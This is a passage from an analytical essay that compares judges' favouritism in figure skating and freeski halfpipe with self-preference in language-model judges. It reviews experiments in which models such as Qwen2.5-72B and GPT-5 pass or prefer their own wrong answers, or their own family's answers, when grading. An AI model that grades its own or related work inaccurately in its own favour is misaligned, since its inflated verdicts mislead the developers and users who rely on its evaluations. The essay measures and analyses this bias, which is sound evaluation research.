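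It is unclear whether the points code increased or reduced the advantage. It should have reduced it, because judges no longer controlled about half of the variation in scores. The table shows a slightly larger advantage than before the scandal, but this depends on the regression. For the points code, Zitzewitz let each skater's usual level change from season to season, which makes sense over six seasons. With one fixed level per skater, as in the two earlier samples, the advantage is only 0.307 points, or about 0.026 of the spread between skaters, which would be well below the pre-scandal figure.

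If anonymity had stopped judges from trading votes but freed them to favour their own skaters, the compatriot judge's mark should have stood out more from the others. Zitzewitz checked this by measuring the gap between the highest mark and the median. Under the points code, the gap was a little wider when a compatriot was on the panel, but the spread among the middle half of the marks was wider by about the same proportion. The judges disagreed more in general, which doesn't look like the result of one judge favouring a compatriot while the others marked honestly.

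### Why skating went back to named marks

When the ISU adopted the points code for all its main competitions in 2004, it kept named marks at Junior Grand Prix events and counted every judge there, so that it could compare the two procedures. Zitzewitz found that a compatriot on the panel added 0.17 points to the judges' marks at junior events, compared with 0.67 at major championships and 1.11 at senior Grand Prix events. This pattern fits the idea that named marks restrain judges. Lower stakes would also be a natural explanation, but in the older data, when all marks had names, Zitzewitz found skating judges more biased at lesser competitions. The evidence is still weak, because junior events differ in many ways, and Zitzewitz treats all events from these years as anonymous and doesn't test the idea.

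The sport eventually dropped anonymity because its members wanted more transparency. In *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) connect the decision with disputed judging at the 2014 Sochi Olympics. They also write that Zitzewitz showed an increase in bias and vote trading under anonymity, but this overstates his finding, because the increase was not statistically significant.

At the ISU's 2014 congress, the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending anonymity. Infobae's *ISU upholds election changes* (2021) reports that the proposal won a majority of the votes but failed because it needed two thirds. It passed two years later. Cinquanta, who was about to step down as president, opposed it because he feared the collusion of 2002 could return, according to Associated Press' *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* (2016).

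Collusion does not seem to have returned on a large scale. In Liu and Shen's data, which begin in the first season after the change, the compatriot premium has fallen since the early seasons. Attaching judges' names to their marks may have contributed, but there is no comparable figure from the years of anonymous judging, and the ISU also widened the execution scale from ±3 to ±5 during the period studied.

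Publishing each judge's marks would also make bias easier to detect in judge models. In sport, when marks are published with judges' names, a couple of dozen performances are enough to detect a typical judge's bias. By contrast, comparing panels with and without a compatriot of the performer showed no clear advantage in the 2,976 performances from before the scandal. If a developer publishes only the average grade from its panel of judge models, outsiders would have to use this weaker method, comparing panels with and without a model related to the candidate. They would need far more data to detect a bias of the same size.

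### Dropping the extremes in freeski halfpipe

Halfpipe is easier to study because the result sheets named the judges throughout. Krumer and colleagues could therefore compare different judges' marks for the same run, in competitions held before and after the federation introduced trimming. They used 29,383 marks from 73 competitions, divided almost equally between the two periods. Their regression resembles Liu and Shen's but allows each judge's generosity to change from season to season.

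Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, about a third as large and no longer statistically significant. Both differences are small on a 100-point scale, but judges in this sport agree closely. In the men's competitions, the earlier difference was 16 percent of the typical disagreement over a single run.

The ranking of the marks shows a similar pattern. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge should give a compatriot the highest mark 20 percent of the time, after breaking ties at random. Before the change, the actual shares were 28.1 percent for men and 27.9 percent for women. On a panel of six, the unbiased share is 16.7 percent, and the actual shares after the change were 19.4 percent for men and 21.2 percent for women. The women's figure is still significantly too high, so trimming didn't eliminate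 the bias for women.

Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming was the main reason the premium fell, but their evidence that it fell is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two periods isn't statistically significant, even though the premium was significant before the rule change and insignificant after. The estimated change is −0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to +0.09. The later premium could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.37 points, the same as the earlier estimate.

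Separate estimates for finals and qualifications don't form a clear pattern either:

| Competition | Premium before | Premium after | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | 0.136 | −0.078 (0.178) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |
| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.016 | −0.403 (0.247) |

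The change is significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the study's ten subgroups, the men's finals. With ten overlapping tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. In the women's finals, where the stakes are just as high, the estimate barely changed, but its standard error is so large that the true change could be considerable in either direction.

### Other explanations for the fall

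The panels grew from five judges to six at the same time, which can reduce the measured premium even if no judge behaves differently. If the compatriot gives 85 and the other four judges give 80, the premium is 5 points. If a sixth judge also gives 85, the average of the others rises to 81 and the premium falls to 4. This 20 percent reduction is the most that an added judge can cause without exceeding the compatriot's mark. Krumer and colleagues point out that the estimated fall of 66 percent is much larger. In practice the mechanical effect is probably close to zero, since the new judge has no reason to side with the compatriot. Panel size is therefore not a good explanation for the fall, unless it also changed the judges' incentives.

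A warning system is a more serious rival explanation. A head judge has always checked for extreme disagreement, and since the 2019/20 season a computer has helped by raising an alert when adjacent marks are far apart. Trimming was therefore used without the alert for at most about one season. A judge who expects an alert has a reason to avoid an inflated mark whether or not the federation trims it. Krumer and colleagues note that overall disagreement among judges did not shrink after the alert was introduced, but judges could have given a few less inflated marks because of it without changing average disagreement much.

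The judges also changed. The study covers 29 judges before trimming, 38 after it and 55 altogether, so only 12 worked in both periods. The premium could have fallen because the federation's newer judges were less partisan. Adjusting for each judge's generosity doesn't rule this out, because a judge can be strict with everyone and still favour compatriots. The most useful test of whether trimming changes behaviour would compare the same 12 judges before and after, although they may have marked too few compatriots for a reliable estimate.

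Snowboard halfpipe would make a good control group because it belongs to the same federation, shares a judges' handbook with freeski and has always used trimming. If its compatriot premium also fell around 2018, the new rule probably didn't cause the drop in freeski. Without such a comparison, the freeski halfpipe results make it plausible, but don't show, that trimming reduces favouritism among judges.

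### Why trimming might change the marks

Krumer and colleagues propose reputation as the mechanism. A judge who regularly favours compatriots will regularly see those marks crossed out in public, and a mark is more likely to count if the judge scores the run honestly.

A partisan judge has a reason to go the other way, because even a dropped mark can raise the score. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which motive will be stronger. A well-known theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin shows that honesty is the best strategy under the median rule when each voter wants the outcome as close as possible to a preferred value, but an honest vote here means one that reports that value. A judge who wants a compatriot to win may want a score of 100, in which case a vote of 100 counts as honest.

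Laboratory evidence is somewhat encouraging. Krumer and colleagues describe two experiments in which people divided a budget between public projects. In one, by Puppe and Rollmann, people voted sincerely more often under the median than under a plain average. In the other, by Louis and colleagues, participants always misreported their preferences, but their reports moved closer to what they really wanted as the trimming increased. Participants had different preferences by design, so neither experiment tested whether a judge would become more impartial about the quality of someone else's work.

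For this mechanism to work on a judge model, the model would need information about the rule, some idea of the marks other judges are likely to give, and the ability to recognise and correct its own favouritism. It normally lacks information about the rule if its prompt contains only the task and the answer to be graded. Most importantly, having a mark dropped would have to matter to it, but a judge model usually starts each grading job with no record of which of its marks were dropped in the last one.

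A developer could supply the missing incentive by training the judge model to stay close to the rest of the panel. But a model rewarded for agreement may also learn any biases the other judges share, and if only agreement is rewarded, it has no incentive to score correctly when the majority is wrong.

The effect of trimming would be much easier to test on judge models than on ski judges. A researcher could have the same model grade the same answers under two prompts, only one of which explains that extreme marks will be dropped and recorded. The panel, the candidates and the rule for combining marks would stay the same. If the model's family preference were just as large under both prompts, trimming could still limit the preference's effect on the final score, but it would not make the judge fairer.

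## Experiments on whether models favour their own answers

A model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and only A is right on 80 of them and only B on the other 20. A perfect judge would pick A's answer 80 times, so if A is the judge and picks its own answer 90 times, only the 10 extra picks suggest self-preference.

An answer key shows how often A was right to prefer its own answer. If A's answer was correct in 78 of the 90 cases, and in the other 12 A picked its own wrong answer over B's correct one, those 12 are harmful self-preference. A had only 20 chances to make that mistake, so its harmful rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The same judge therefore chooses itself 90 percent of the time, overstates its win rate by 10 points and has a harmful rate of 60 percent. Researchers who seem to contradict each other are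 often reporting different measures among these three.

Early studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly compared the scores a judge model gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers, on tasks with no objectively correct answer, such as conversation and summarization. They usually found that judges scored their own answers higher, and the gap was often larger for stronger models. Fair scoring would also produce this pattern, because stronger models tend to write better answers.

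### Questions with a checkable answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* used tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short programming tasks with tests (MBPP+). The eleven judges were open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The opponents were the same for every judge, which makes the judges' results comparable.

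Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500 and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73 percent of the time. Both MATH500 figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. In 1,000 such choices of its own answer, about 34 would be wrong, out of only about 40 cases where the opponent's answer was the right one.

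Harmful rates tended to be higher in stronger models, particularly on mathematics and factual questions. The study contrasts Qwen2.5-72B's 86 percent with the 55 percent of MATH500 comparisons in which the model chose its own answer. This is a little unfair, since the 55 percent is calculated over all comparisons, including those where both answers were correct and a tie was the sensible verdict.

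A judge can also have a high harmful rate without favouring answers because they are its own. A model that misunderstands a question when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and will then favour any answer that makes the same mistake. The answer key shows that the judge picked a wrong answer, but not whether it would have picked the same answer if another model had written it.

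### Outside models as gold judges

Much of the work that judge models grade has no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used the combined verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the gold label. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

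Here $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer to question $x$ is than the other answer, and $b$ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning, which is 50 percent when the answers are equally good, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. In practice, the score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give them.

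One comparison shows why the subtraction is useful. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judges put the rate at 54.5 percent, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0 percent. Without the gold label, the difference between the two models' ratings would suggest that at least one had favoured itself, and Qwen would be an obvious candidate.

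Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with the same Llama opponent on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates.

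The gold judges are too imprecise to detect small differences. On 100 requests, human annotators agreed with them 74 percent of the time. The annotators gave the stronger of two Llama models a win rate of 63 percent, and the gold judges gave it 66 percent. That 3-point gap is larger than the 14-billion-parameter model's DBG score, though it comes from a small sample.

The smallest model's high score has a different problem, since a model can also score high by guessing. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will choose its own about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8 percent of the time, that gives it a DBG score of 42.

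### Swapping one wrong answer for another

To separate bad judging from self-preference, Dani Roytburg and colleagues added a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They began by splitting bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{SP} - \text{Acc} = (1 - \text{Acc})\,h - \text{Acc}\,(1 - l)$$

$\text{SP}$ is how often the judge votes for its own answer, and $\text{Acc}$ is how often that answer is the better one. The judge votes for its own answer at the harmful rate $h$ when that answer is worse, and at rate $l$ when it is better. In the example with models A and B, the bias is 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, because A votes for its own worse answer in 12% of all comparisons and fails to vote for its own better answer in 2%.

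The formula explains much of the apparent conflict over model size. A strong model is rarely wrong, so $1 - \text{Acc}$ is small, and the model's total bias can be small even if $h$ is large.

The control deals with $h$. Take a question on which the judge $J$ gave a worse answer than some reference model $R$. Find another model $K$ that also gave a worse answer than $R$, and ask the judge to compare $K$'s answer with $R$'s:

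$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)$$

Here $o$ is a model's answer, and $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers, averaged over both orders. If several other models also failed the question, the researchers averaged over them. The average of $\Delta$ is the surplus, the part of the harmful rate that depends on the judge having written the answer. If A in the example also picked other models' wrong answers over B's correct ones 55 percent of the time, its surplus would be 5 percentage points rather than 60.

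For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the control used 50 wrong answers. The model voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 62.0 percent, and the surplus was 19.3 points. It must therefore have voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 62.0 − 19.3 = 42.7 percent. More than two thirds of the original figure had nothing to do with who wrote the answer, but the surplus is still large and statistically significant. (The harmful rate for this model was 73 percent in the original experiment, which counted verdicts instead of averaging probabilities.)

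The surpluses for all eleven judges on the three checkable tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5* | 2.8 | −0.4* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4* | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8* | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5* |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1* | −12.6* | −0.3* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7* | 0.3* | 1.0 |
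| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.1* | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8* | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6* | −5.9* | 0.0* |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4* | 0.9* | 8.4 |

*Not significantly above zero.

Self-preference remains after the control mainly in the larger Qwen and Llama models. It is hard to find in mathematics, partly because strong models made few mistakes there. The figure of 20.0 for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers.

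With the control, self-preference on AlpacaEval rises with model size, the reverse of the pattern in the DBG scores. The smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8 percent of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0 percent of the time, so it was guessing. Against the same Llama opponent, the gap between the two rates was 3.3 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. The small models were bad judges, while the larger ones judged better but had a real preference for their own answers.

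Roytburg and colleagues also reran an early experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This gap may reflect quality rather than a bias against its own work, because the other summaries came from models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's, even though they also lost to the reference.

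The main weakness of the method is that two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. The researchers checked this by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the surplus was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. This is the best evidence that the surplus doesn't come only from the judges' own errors about which answer is correct, since a judge making such an error should have rated the same wrong answer equally well from any model. But the size of the effect depends a good deal on the choice of substitutes. When the researchers used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the surpluses were 7.9, 3.9 and 2.1, and only the one for Qwen2.5-72B was clearly above zero.

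### What the 51 and 89.6 percent measure

Roytburg and colleagues write in their conclusion that only 10.4 percent of self-preference exceeds the control. In a summary for lay readers on the conference's website, they write that the signature of real self-preference is absent in 89.6 percent of reported instances. The figures in their abstract are easy to misread. They write there that 51 percent of earlier examples keep their statistical significance, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if the surviving half contained nearly all of the bias.

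The results table supports only the version in the conclusion. The surplus is significantly above zero in 28 of the table's 54 combinations of judge and dataset, or 52 percent, which is close to the 51 in the abstract. For each combination, the researchers also calculated the percentage reduction from the original harmful rate to the surplus. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the original rate was 62.0 and the surplus was 19.3, a reduction of 68.9 percent. These reductions average 89.6 percent if the four results on news summaries are left out.

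The 89.6 percent figure is an average reduction across combinations, not a share of judges or verdicts, and the remaining 10.4 percent is not spread evenly. Some reductions exceed 100 percent because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own, and these offset real surpluses elsewhere. In the 28 combinations with a significant surplus, the average reduction is about 75 percent, so about a quarter of the original harmful rate remains.

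Counting significant results also has a drawback, because significance depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the size of the surplus. Llama-3.1-8B's surplus of 1.0 point on code is significant, while Qwen2.5-7B's surplus of 9.4 points on mathematics, based on 29 wrong answers, narrowly misses significance.

### Self-preference under rubrics

In all of these experiments the judge compared two answers. Pombal and colleagues instead tested judges that grade one answer at a time with a rubric. They used twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as both judges and candidates on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 requests with conditions that a program can check. They took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, and asked the judge whether the code would pass each test. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has many conditions that require judgment.

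Their measure starts with the conditions that a candidate $G$ really fails. $O(J,G)$ is the share of these that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated candidates } G}$$

A judge that passes 6 percent of its own failures and 4 percent of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, and a judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. The larger judges had these ratios:

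| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47* | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30* | 5.97 | 1.00* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98* | 1.78 | 0.93* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12* | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83* | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03* | 1.10 |

*The 95 percent interval includes 1.

A ratio as high as GPT-5's 20 can come from two small rates. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so it probably passed very little of the failing code from unrelated models. If it passed 0.5 percent of that code, a ratio of 20 would mean that it passed 10 percent of its own failing code.

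A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, though it was zero in the easiest, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its high ratio. But this control is weaker than an answer swap, because it measures how hard an answer is for the average judge to grade. If GPT-5 writes faulty code because it misreads the problem, it may misread it the same way when judging, even if other judges don't.

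Other results suggest that part of the 20 comes from hard-to-spot mistakes. A majority vote of five judges, only one of them GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failing code about four times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models.

On HealthBench, the researchers came closer to a swap by using only conditions that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was 1.30 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as one by GPT-oss-120B, and 1.46 times as likely when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both ratios are based on thousands of conditions and are clearly above 1. This is good evidence that GPT-5 favours its own answers, and an effect of this size is much more believable than a factor of 20.

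The gold label for HealthBench was a majority vote of five large judge models, one from each family. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and the smallest Gemma model by 10.9. The Llama models showed no such tendency. These figures may be too low, because the five voters always included either the judge itself or another model from its family. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

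Judges overrated themselves more on negative conditions, which describe a fault and take points away, and on topics such as communication and when to refer someone to emergency care. They overrated themselves less on whether an answer followed instructions. On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference than rubrics did, while direct scoring produced about as much as rubrics. The researchers left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this comparison of methods to save money.

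### Measuring bias without human labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of equally good answers, because a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. They had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart.

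Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. Many judges change their verdict with the order, so the researchers needed a baseline. They gave the judge pairs of equal answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders. The bias is the rate for the judge's own answers minus this baseline:

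$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias, 0.307. It picked its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. The bias was 0.226 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.152 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, and picked its own answer 19.3 percent of the time. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

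Almost half of the models had negative results, which is surprising after the other experiments, and there are reasons to be careful with these results. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap that counts as equal. If they rate Claude's style more highly than Claude does, Claude will often prefer answers that they score as equal to its own. As a check, three human experts grouped answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs chosen to be difficult.

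Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In the baseline, the designated answer is as likely to be the long one as the short one, so a judge's preference for long answers cancels out. The preference doesn't cancel out when one answer is the judge's own and the judge tends to write long answers. The baseline mainly corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers. The measure is useful for finding judges that choose their own answers unusually often or rarely, but it can't separate self-preference from a general preference for style.

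Some of the models may have been unable to do the task. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could identify the better of two answers that differed greatly in quality. DeepSeek-R1 did so 55 percent of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 51 percent, hardly better than chance, so their bias scores of about −0.1 mean very little. Both are strong reasoning models, and the required one-letter reply may have caused their poor results.

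A model's self-preference also changes with the task, so a single measurement should not be treated as a fixed property of the model. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest surplus of any judge on MMLU, none on MATH500 and a bias of −0.151 in the test with equal answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too lenient with its own code but not with its own medical answers.

### Whether capability or reasoning reduces it

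A more capable judge gives fewer wrong answers that it could favour, but capability doesn't seem to reduce its preference for those that remain. In the Qwen2.5 results on MMLU, the number of wrong answers fell from 173 for the smallest model to 50 for the largest, while the surplus rose from 2.8 to 19.3 points. Multiplying the two gives about 5 extra votes for its own wrong answers from the smallest model and between 9 and 11 from each of the larger ones. Making the judge ten times larger, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, therefore left the number of extra votes about the same.

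The pattern is less consistent in other model families. The larger Gemma 2 model showed no significant surplus on MMLU or MATH500. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Of the 13 models that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral.

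The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict had lower rates of harmful self-preference on mathematics and factual questions, and models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. This is to be expected, because a judge that works through a problem again has a chance to find its own mistake.

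However, a lower harmful rate may only mean better judging, and the answer swap gives less consistent results. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the swap with five judges that reasoned first, and the surplus fell in 11 of 15 comparisons. On MMLU, it fell for all five judges, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 17.1 to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. On mathematics, it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests contained very different numbers of wrong answers, and the researchers call the evidence that reasoning helps limited.

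Results from newer models are also inconclusive. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 on IFEval and found ratios of 1.71, 1.48 and 1.60 at low, medium and high effort, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent. The ratio can rise even when a judge becomes less lenient to every model, including itself. For example, if a judge at first passes 20 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of others', then later passes 8 percent of its own and 5 percent of others', the ratio rises from 1 to 1.6.

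Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, and the two reasoning versions had scores of 4.8 and 0.6. Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate, but these results don't show that it reliably removes self-preference.

### Tests on newer models

Almost all the judges in the answer-swap experiment date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest judges in the rubric experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. All these judges are at least a generation behind the best public models of December 2026. Several studies from the second half of 2026 check for self-preference, but they use simpler methods, mostly comparing each judge with the other judges of the same answer, as researchers do in sport.

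The experiments' results vary. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, all eight judges favoured their own answers. They included two Qwen models whose answers the judges collectively ranked last and put first less than 1 percent of the time, so answer quality can't explain why those two favoured their own.

*Re-Search* (2026) scores models on how well they question another model about research papers. Its judges included Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, successors to models in the rubric experiments. Each judge rated its own family's questioner 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This effect was small compared with ordinary differences in strictness: Gemma 4 rated every questioner about 1.2 points above the other judges. The Qwen judge ranked its own family's questioner last, even with the higher rating.

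Two other checks found very little favouritism. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about teaching children to read, counted how often a judge accepted a short answer that the other two judges had rejected. Judges were not meaningfully more lenient to models from their own developer. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, judges gave much higher scores to models from their own developer, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared those scores with the other judges' scores for the same translation. When a judge scored its own model's work, the average of the three judges rose by only about 0.01.

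The low figures may partly reflect the tasks, since a short answer that is plainly right or wrong gives a judge little opportunity to favour its own. None of these four checks replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one, so they can't distinguish self-preference from taste or a shared mistake. Repeating the swap on current models would require much harder questions, because Qwen2.5-72B already made too few mistakes on MATH500 for a precise estimate.

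## Experiments on favour towards related and similar models

Like a skating judge marking a compatriot, a model grading another model from its own family did not produce the work but may have learned its standards from the same place. Awuni and colleagues ran the experiment on this that most resembles a sports study. They took a large and a small model from each of four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collected one answer per family to each of 194 open-ended requests. The four answers to each request make six pairs, and a judge from every family compared every pair in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own output.

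An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdicts conflicted. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. Each pair of answers splits one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. A judge can therefore raise its support for one family only by lowering its total support for the others, whereas a skating judge can give every skater high marks.

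### Comparing candidates or comparing judges

The obvious way to look for family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. The alternative is to keep the candidate and change the judge. The published matrix has the figures for both:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Its judge's average support for the other three families |
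|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 percentage points more from their own judge than from the other three. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460 on average, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. These gaps differ because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, but rated Yi's poorly.

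A little algebra shows why the two comparisons disagree. Write judge $j$'s support for candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how strong the candidate family is in the eyes of the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. The $b$ terms sum to zero over the four families, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. For a family $f$, its own judge's support is $0.5 + b_f + \gamma_{ff}$. The same judge's support for the other three families must average $0.5 - (b_f + \gamma_{ff})/3$, while the other three judges' support for $f$ averages $0.5 + b_f - \gamma_{ff}/3$. Subtracting gives

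$$\text{comparing candidates: } \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) \qquad \text{comparing judges: } \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The strength term $b_f$ affects comparisons between candidates but cancels out in comparisons between judges. For Qwen, $b_f$ is 0.063 and $\gamma_{ff}$ is 0.057. Yi has the same $\gamma_{ff}$, but its $b_f$ is −0.060, so when candidates are compared, Yi's weakness almost exactly offsets its judge's preference.

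Across the four families, the gap between candidates had a correlation of 0.95 with family strength, which Awuni and colleagues estimated from wins and losses. The gap between judges had a correlation of −0.24 with strength. Four families are too few for either correlation to mean much by itself, but the formula explains why the first is so high.

The within-performance method in sport also compares judges. The term $b_c$ has the same role as Liu and Shen's performance fixed effect, and both absorb any bias that all the judges share.

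By this measure, every family got significantly more support from its own judge, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Comparing candidates gives the same average, because their strengths cancel out over the whole panel, but it divides the preference wrongly among the families.

About 5 of the 6.7 points come from related judges' extra support for their own family, and the other 1.7 come from unrelated judges' lower support. On average, families got 0.551 from their own judge and 0.483 from the others, where 0.5 is neutral. When the Gemma judge favours Gemma, it gives less support to Qwen, Llama and Yi, which lowers the figure that each of those families' own judges is compared with. This looks like the competitor penalty in sport, but here it follows from sharing out one point per pair and needs no strategy.

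### Better answers or more familiar ones

To check whether quality explained the preference, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. They dropped one researcher's labels under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, adding the human verdict to a regression raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

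Controlling for quality, length or any other property of the answers alone can't remove much of the effect. Every answer in this design is graded by one related judge and three unrelated ones, so good answers are no more likely than bad ones to be graded by a related judge. The human labels would be more useful for checking the cases where the related judge disagrees with the other three. If the humans usually agreed with the related judge, it would be detecting merits that the others miss.

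Any explanation of favour towards related models has to involve something that differs from judge to judge, such as how predictable each answer is to the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. When they added the difference in probability between the two answers to the regression, the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 percent. In terms of odds, the advantage of having a related judge fell from about 35 percent to about 12 percent but remained statistically significant.

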